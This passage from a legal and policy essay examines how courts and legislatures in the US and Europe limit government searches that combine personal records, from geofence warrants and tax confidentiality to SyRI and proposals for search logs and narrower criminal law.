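The law firm Stevens & Lee suggests in *Chatrie and the Future of Digital Privacy* that the ruling may end the mosaic theory in practice. For phone locations, judges no longer need to decide how much data police can collect before it counts as a search. For most other records, they still start from the third-party doctrine, under which people generally lose constitutional protection for information they give to a business. The Supreme Court created the doctrine in cases about bank records and dialled phone numbers, which *Chatrie* did not overrule.

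A search for violations would rely heavily on bank records such as the teacher's statements, which the police can get without a warrant. They would probably need a warrant to get her messages about "the June money" from the company that stores them, because the majority compared location history to emails, photographs and calendars. In his dissent, Justice Samuel Alito wrote that the third-party doctrine, which leaves bank records unprotected, also covers a log of Venmo payments, so a tenant who pays by app may be leaving a record of the rent that the police can get without a warrant.

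Congress partly filled this gap in 1978 by generally requiring federal agencies to use a subpoena or another formal demand to get bank records, and usually to tell the customer. But an agency can often issue a subpoena without persuading a judge that anyone has committed a crime. The Supreme Court said in 1950 that an agency may investigate merely because it wants assurance that nobody is breaking the law.

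Where it applies, the warrant requirement would stop most searches that start from a person. A judge must find a fair probability that the search will produce evidence of a crime, and an officer who has only the teacher's name can't show that. Lopez doubts that judges will apply the rule strictly. They usually assess a search after it has found evidence against the defendant in front of them, and they may admit that evidence even if the warrant was invalid, as long as the police relied on the warrant in good faith. Google objected to 3,000 geofence warrants that judges had already signed, and the police did not pursue 2,500 of them.

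Google has since moved location history onto users' own phones and says it can no longer answer geofence warrants. The UNC School of Government's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) notes that other companies still collect similar data, for example through the Starbucks app.

### American laws on matching and tax records

Most of the discrepancies described so far came from records that an agency already held or got from another agency. The main federal limit on sharing records between agencies is the Privacy Act of 1974, which generally prohibits an agency from disclosing a person's record without her written consent. The act has broad exceptions. An agency can share records for a "routine use" that it has publicly announced and that is compatible with its reason for collecting them. It can also share them when the head of another agency requests them in writing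 for law enforcement purposes.

People also find it hard to get compensation. A judge found that the agencies had broken the Privacy Act by matching the pilot Stanmore Cooper's files, but Cooper lost his claim for distress because the Supreme Court held that the act covers only financial losses.

Congress added rules for computer matching in 1988. Before two agencies compare files to check benefits, they must sign a written agreement and publish a notice. If they find a match, they must verify it independently and usually give the person 30 days to respond before cutting her payments. Similar rules in Australia would have prohibited much of what the Robodebt scheme did.

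The 1988 rules do not cover most tax matching. They also exempt law enforcement agencies gathering evidence against a named person they are already investigating. The safeguards therefore apply when the government screens a million benefit claimants for one violation, but may not apply when it picks one person and compares her files. The statute doesn't specify how much suspicion an agency needs to open an investigation.

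Tax records have stronger protection. Congress made them confidential in 1976, after President Nixon's White House had tried to use the IRS against his opponents. Prosecutors need a judge's order to get someone's tax return for a non-tax case, and they must show reasonable cause to believe that a specific crime was committed. This would stop them from reading the teacher's returns in the hope of finding a crime.

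Agencies can get some other information from the IRS, including addresses, through a written request that identifies the taxpayer and explains why the information is relevant to a criminal investigation. ICE relied on this exception for its mass request, which shows how an agency can use an exception written for individual cases to search in bulk when a computer prepares the list.

IRS staff may use the same records to enforce tax law. Since 1998 it has been a crime for the president, the vice president, their staff or most cabinet members to ask the IRS to audit a particular taxpayer. This is perhaps the closest American law comes to prohibiting what Jackson feared. But the law exempts the Attorney General and covers only the IRS, so it would not have applied to Pulte's mortgage referrals.

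The government can avoid many of these limits by buying data. Just Security's *Fencing with Fourth Amendment* notes that *Chatrie* did not address purchases from data brokers, which might reveal as much as a warrant to Google. A bill before the Senate, S. 4082, would limit police purchases of data that would otherwise require a warrant. The House passed an earlier version in 2024, but the Senate did not. The bill would not stop an employer or a former spouse from buying the same data.

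### European limits

Germany's Federal Constitutional Court accepted the premise of the mosaic theory long before *Maynard*. Its 1983 ruling on the national census established a right to informational self-determination, a person's right to decide how others use data about her (Günther 2026, *Perfect Lawmaking and Perfect Legal Compliance*). The court reasoned that no data is trivial under automatic processing, because any item can become important when combined with others.

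In February 2023 the court applied this to police software. Hesse's police were using hessenDATA, a program based on Palantir's software, to link information from separate files. The court held that combining files can be a new intrusion even when the police collected each item lawfully, because the result may reveal information that no single file contained. How serious the intrusion is depends on how much data the police use, how sensitive it is and how the software analyses it. For the most serious kinds of analysis, the police need specific signs of danger to something as important as someone's life or liberty. The laws of Hesse and Hamburg had no adequate threshold, so the court struck down Hamburg's and gave Hesse until the end of September to replace its own.

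This sliding scale is another answer to Kerr because judges don't have to say on which day a mosaic begins, but it makes it harder for the police to predict what judges will allow. The ruling would prevent the German police from running a powerful analysis on someone merely because an officer dislikes her. It would do less to stop a simple look-up in one file, and it did not cover tax offices or private searchers.

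In February 2020 the District Court of The Hague ruled that the law behind SyRI, a Dutch government system that looked for signs of benefit and tax fraud, violated the right to private life in the European Convention on Human Rights. SyRI could combine up to 17 categories of data, including work, taxes, benefits, property, debts and education. Officials used it on whole neighbourhoods, often poor ones. The government had refused to disclose how the system scored people, so neither they nor the judges could check it.

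The court accepted that the government could link data to fight fraud if it had better safeguards and explained more. SyRI searches also started from neighbourhoods, so the judgment does not directly cover a search that starts from one person. But a government would struggle to show that a secret search through 17 kinds of record was a proportionate response to the teacher's summer rent.

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation includes purpose limitation, the rule that data collected for one purpose may not be freely used for another. This rule would normally prevent a letting website from searching its hosts' messages for tax offences and selling the results. National laws can make exceptions for policing and tax collection, and the EU itself made one when it required such websites to report hosts' income. The regulation also does not apply to purely personal activity, which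 might cover a former spouse who reads old emails and keeps what he learns to himself.

Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that predict whether someone will commit a crime based solely on profiling or personality traits. The ban does not cover software that helps officials assess a person's involvement in crime from verifiable facts directly linked to criminal activity. It would probably not apply to a search for the teacher's undeclared rent, because the search would look for past conduct and rely on bank payments.

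### Searching from the offence to the person

The American legal scholar Jane Bambauer wants the law to pay more attention to where a search starts. In *Filtered Dragnets and the Anti-Authoritarian Fourth Amendment*, she supports using software to search huge amounts of data for whoever committed a crime, under strict conditions. The search must start with a crime, not a person. The police must receive nothing until the software finds strong evidence against someone, and then only what is relevant to that crime. DNA matching comes close to meeting these conditions, since a laboratory can compare a crime-scene sample with thousands of profiles and report only the match.

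Bambauer argues that such searches could solve more crimes and also protect privacy, because the police would need to question or follow fewer innocent people. But she worries that the searches would work too well, because American law prohibits too much, punishes too harshly and lets officials choose whom to pursue. People put up with this partly because the police detect so little. If detection became nearly perfect, almost everyone would depend on officials choosing not to pursue them.

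Geofence warrants show why someone other than the police should control the filter. In a separate opinion in *Chatrie*, Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson noted that officers at first wanted further data on all 19 devices and narrowed the list only because Google insisted. They also obtained the names of two apparently innocent people, so the filter fell well short of Bambauer's standard.

Requiring software to start from an offence would not by itself prevent someone from searching for a chosen person's violations. Suppose a program searches everyone's records for undeclared rent, then for unlicensed work, and so on through 200 offences. Each search starts from an offence, as required, but an official who keeps the results can sort them by name and look up the teacher. Based on the earlier figures for 200 rules, the results would include at least one provable violation for most of the population.

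Her evidence threshold would help with false matches but would be hard to meet for rare violations. Suppose the police may see a name only if there is at least an even chance that the person is guilty. In the earlier example of noncitizen voters, a program that caught 95% of violators would meet that threshold only if it wrongly flagged no more than about one in 5,300 eligible voters. Records also rarely prove intent, so the threshold would be easiest to meet for offences that don't require it, many of which are trivial.

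Bambauer recognises that filtering is not enough, so she also wants courts to require the police to use these searches even-handedly, and to allow arrest and imprisonment only for conduct bad enough to deserve them. An official could then do little with a list of trivial violations. But the Supreme Court would have to abandon decisions that let the police arrest people for very minor offences and stop drivers on a pretext. She calls her agenda "almost embarrassingly" ambitious and says that better detection and narrower criminal law must arrive together. The police seem likelier to get the software first, which would give them the power she fears without the limits.

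### Logs, separate files and fewer rules

Some remedies would not require new constitutional law. Agencies could log every search of personal records, with the name of the official who ran it and the reason. An auditor could then distinguish searches that check many people for one violation from searches that check one person against many rules to find something to use against them. The log could also help a defendant who claims selective prosecution.

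Requiring searchers to give reasons may also discourage casual searches. The FBI's searches for Americans in a database of foreign intelligence intercepts fell from about 119,000 in 2022 to about 57,000 in 2023, according to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, after the bureau tightened its rules on justification and approval. The totals don't show how many of the searches it stopped making would have been improper. Logs also depend on an auditor whom the searcher can't dismiss or defund, and they don't record searches of data that someone has copied elsewhere.

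Keeping databases separate would restore some practical obscurity. An official who had to send requests to five agencies would need a better reason to look someone up than one who could type a name into a single search box. But separation could prevent useful comparisons, such as the payroll check that cleared Child Benefit claimants and the matching that keeps Danish tax evasion low.

Two agencies can use a cryptographic technique called private set intersection to find out which people appear in both their files without showing each other the rest. An agency could still look up one person by submitting a list with only that person's name on it, so the agencies would also need a minimum list size and a check that nobody had filled the list with invented names.

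Notice and a right to reply would help most with false leads. If an agency had to tell people what it had found and wait before acting, the woman in the Robodebt example could explain when she had earned her money, provided she had enough time and a question she could realistically answer. A chance to reply does little for someone who did break the rule, and an early warning could let a serious fraudster destroy evidence.

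Shorter time limits would help people whose violations are real but old. For the man with 18 offences in the earlier example, cutting the limit from five years to two would reduce the number prosecutors could still charge from three to about one. But people who hide serious fraud well would escape more often. Legislators could avoid this by shortening the limit only for minor offences. Agencies could also delete old records, which would protect people from private searchers too.

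Repealing minor offences addresses the first of the six conditions. In the earlier example of clustered violations, cutting the list from 200 rules to 40 reduces the share of people with a provable violation from 60% to 24%. But many small rules have a purpose, and people would object to repealing speed limits or food hygiene standards. Legislators could replace criminal penalties with warnings or small fines, but an official who wanted to bother the teacher could still fine her repeatedly.

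### Should the authorities punish every violation?

Another way to stop officials from choosing targets would be to have software find every violation and give everyone the same penalty. The teacher's politics would then not matter. Elizabeth Joh, an American law professor, argued in 2007 that automating traffic enforcement could leave the police with fewer pretexts for stopping drivers.

Full enforcement might also force legislators to notice bad laws. President Ulysses Grant said in 1869 that he knew no better way to get such laws repealed than to enforce them strictly. Connecticut's ban on contraceptives is good evidence for this. In 1961 the Supreme Court declined to rule on the ban because the state hardly ever enforced it. Two people then opened a birth control clinic, the police arrested them, and in 1965 the court struck down the ban. People who rarely face a bad law have less reason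 to fight it, and may find it harder to get a court to hear their case.

*AI Surveillance Is Being Supercharged*, an essay on the security expert Bruce Schneier's blog, Schneier on Security, draws the opposite lesson from history. It argues that if people knew that systems would notice every act of littering or jaywalking and fine them on the spot, they would avoid lawful but unusual behaviour as well as violations. Same-sex relationships and marijuana, it notes, were illegal in many places for decades before the public came to accept them. Some people had to break the law and live openly enough for others to change their minds. If surveillance deters that, the essay says, social progress "becomes impossible".

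"Impossible" is too strong, since people can campaign against a law while obeying it. But the argument exposes a weakness in Grant's. The clinic in Connecticut won because many people already used contraceptives and thought the ban absurd. If the state had caught and punished every one of the first couples to use them, the clinic might have had much less support. Strict enforcement can help get rid of a law that most people already break, but it may preserve a law against a small and unpopular group.

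Günther, a legal theorist in Frankfurt, objects to the ideal of perfect compliance. He describes proposals for laws that software would tailor to each person, such as a speed limit of 51.2 miles an hour for one driver on one rainy afternoon, which her car could enforce automatically. Günther thinks this misunderstands law, which people follow by understanding it, judging how it applies and answering for their choices. If machines do this for them, people may lose the ability to make moral judgments, including the judgment that a law is wrong.

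He accepts that this is a matter of degree, and that it would be hard to oppose a device that stops a drunk driver from starting a car. His argument also applies more strongly to machines that make violations impossible than to searches that find them afterwards. The teacher was free to leave the rent off her return, and she can still be asked why she did.

The case for full enforcement also depends on penalties changing. A $200 fine with a 1% chance of detection costs an offender $2 per violation on average. If detection became certain and the fine stayed the same, the average cost would rise to $200. Legislators would have to cut the fine to $2 to keep the same average, and an agency that had come to depend on the income from fines might resist.

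Automatic detection doesn't guarantee equal treatment either, since people still decide which violations the software looks for, as the racial gap in IRS audits showed. Günther warns that a state with detailed knowledge of everyone would deal with each citizen separately, without letting her see how it treats others. When the teacher gets a letter about her rental income, she can't tell whether every other landlord in town got one too. The tax authority could tell her by publishing how many people had the same discrepancy and what it did in those cases.
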